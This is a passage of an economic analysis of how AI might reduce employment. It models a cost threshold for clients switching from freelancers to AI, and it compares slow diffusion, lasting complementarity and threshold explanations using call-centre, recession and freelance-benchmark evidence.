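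AI can improve a great deal before it reduces employment, because clients may have no reason to use it until it saves them money. Suppose a client can hire a freelancer for $200, or first spend $50 on an AI attempt and $30 worth of time checking it, then hire the freelancer only if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds 15.8% of the time, trying it first costs an average of $248, so clients would go straight to the freelancer. At 39% it costs $202, and freelancers still get all the work. At 41% it costs $198, so every client would try the AI first, and freelancers would suddenly lose 41% of their projects. Real clients have different costs, which would spread the fall over a longer period, but employment could still look stable until shortly before it dropped.

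All three explanations fit the present numbers. They differ in what they imply for the next few years:

| What to watch | Slow diffusion | Lasting complementarity | Threshold not yet reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that use AI heavily | Cut jobs gradually, years ahead of their rivals | Keep or add staff, even as AI improves | Cut few jobs until AI can do the whole job, then many quickly |
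| Young workers in exposed jobs | The gap widens slowly | The gap levels off or closes | The gap jumps, and older workers follow |
| Freelance work once AI can do most projects | Demand declines over many years | Freelancers take on bigger projects and earn as much | Demand collapses within a year or two |
| Labour's share of income | Drifts down | Holds steady or rises | Falls fast once many jobs cross the threshold |

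Call-centre employment has fallen even though AI has made the staff more productive, which counts somewhat against lasting complementarity, at least for routine work. The decline has been gradual, so it fits slow diffusion best so far. But it has also been getting steeper, with the largest drop in the latest quarter, as would happen if companies were crossing a threshold at different times.

These data cannot show what employers would do with an AI that did an average worker's whole job for less money, because nobody sells one yet. They also don't measure political influence or the risk of a takeover, either of which could change while employment stayed high.

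A recession would complicate the comparison, since unemployment would rise under all three explanations. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about one worker in eleven, but companies have historically saved such layoffs for downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank expects another year of little hiring and little firing before then, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The recovery would be more informative than the recession. If companies rehired for the jobs they had cut, AI had probably been an excuse for the layoffs, but if output returned to its old level without those jobs, AI had probably replaced the people who did them.

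Freelance work may provide a test sooner. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months. Even if it only doubled each year, it would pass 50% in early 2028. If clients were still hiring as many designers and animators two years after that, it would be strong evidence against the threshold explanation.
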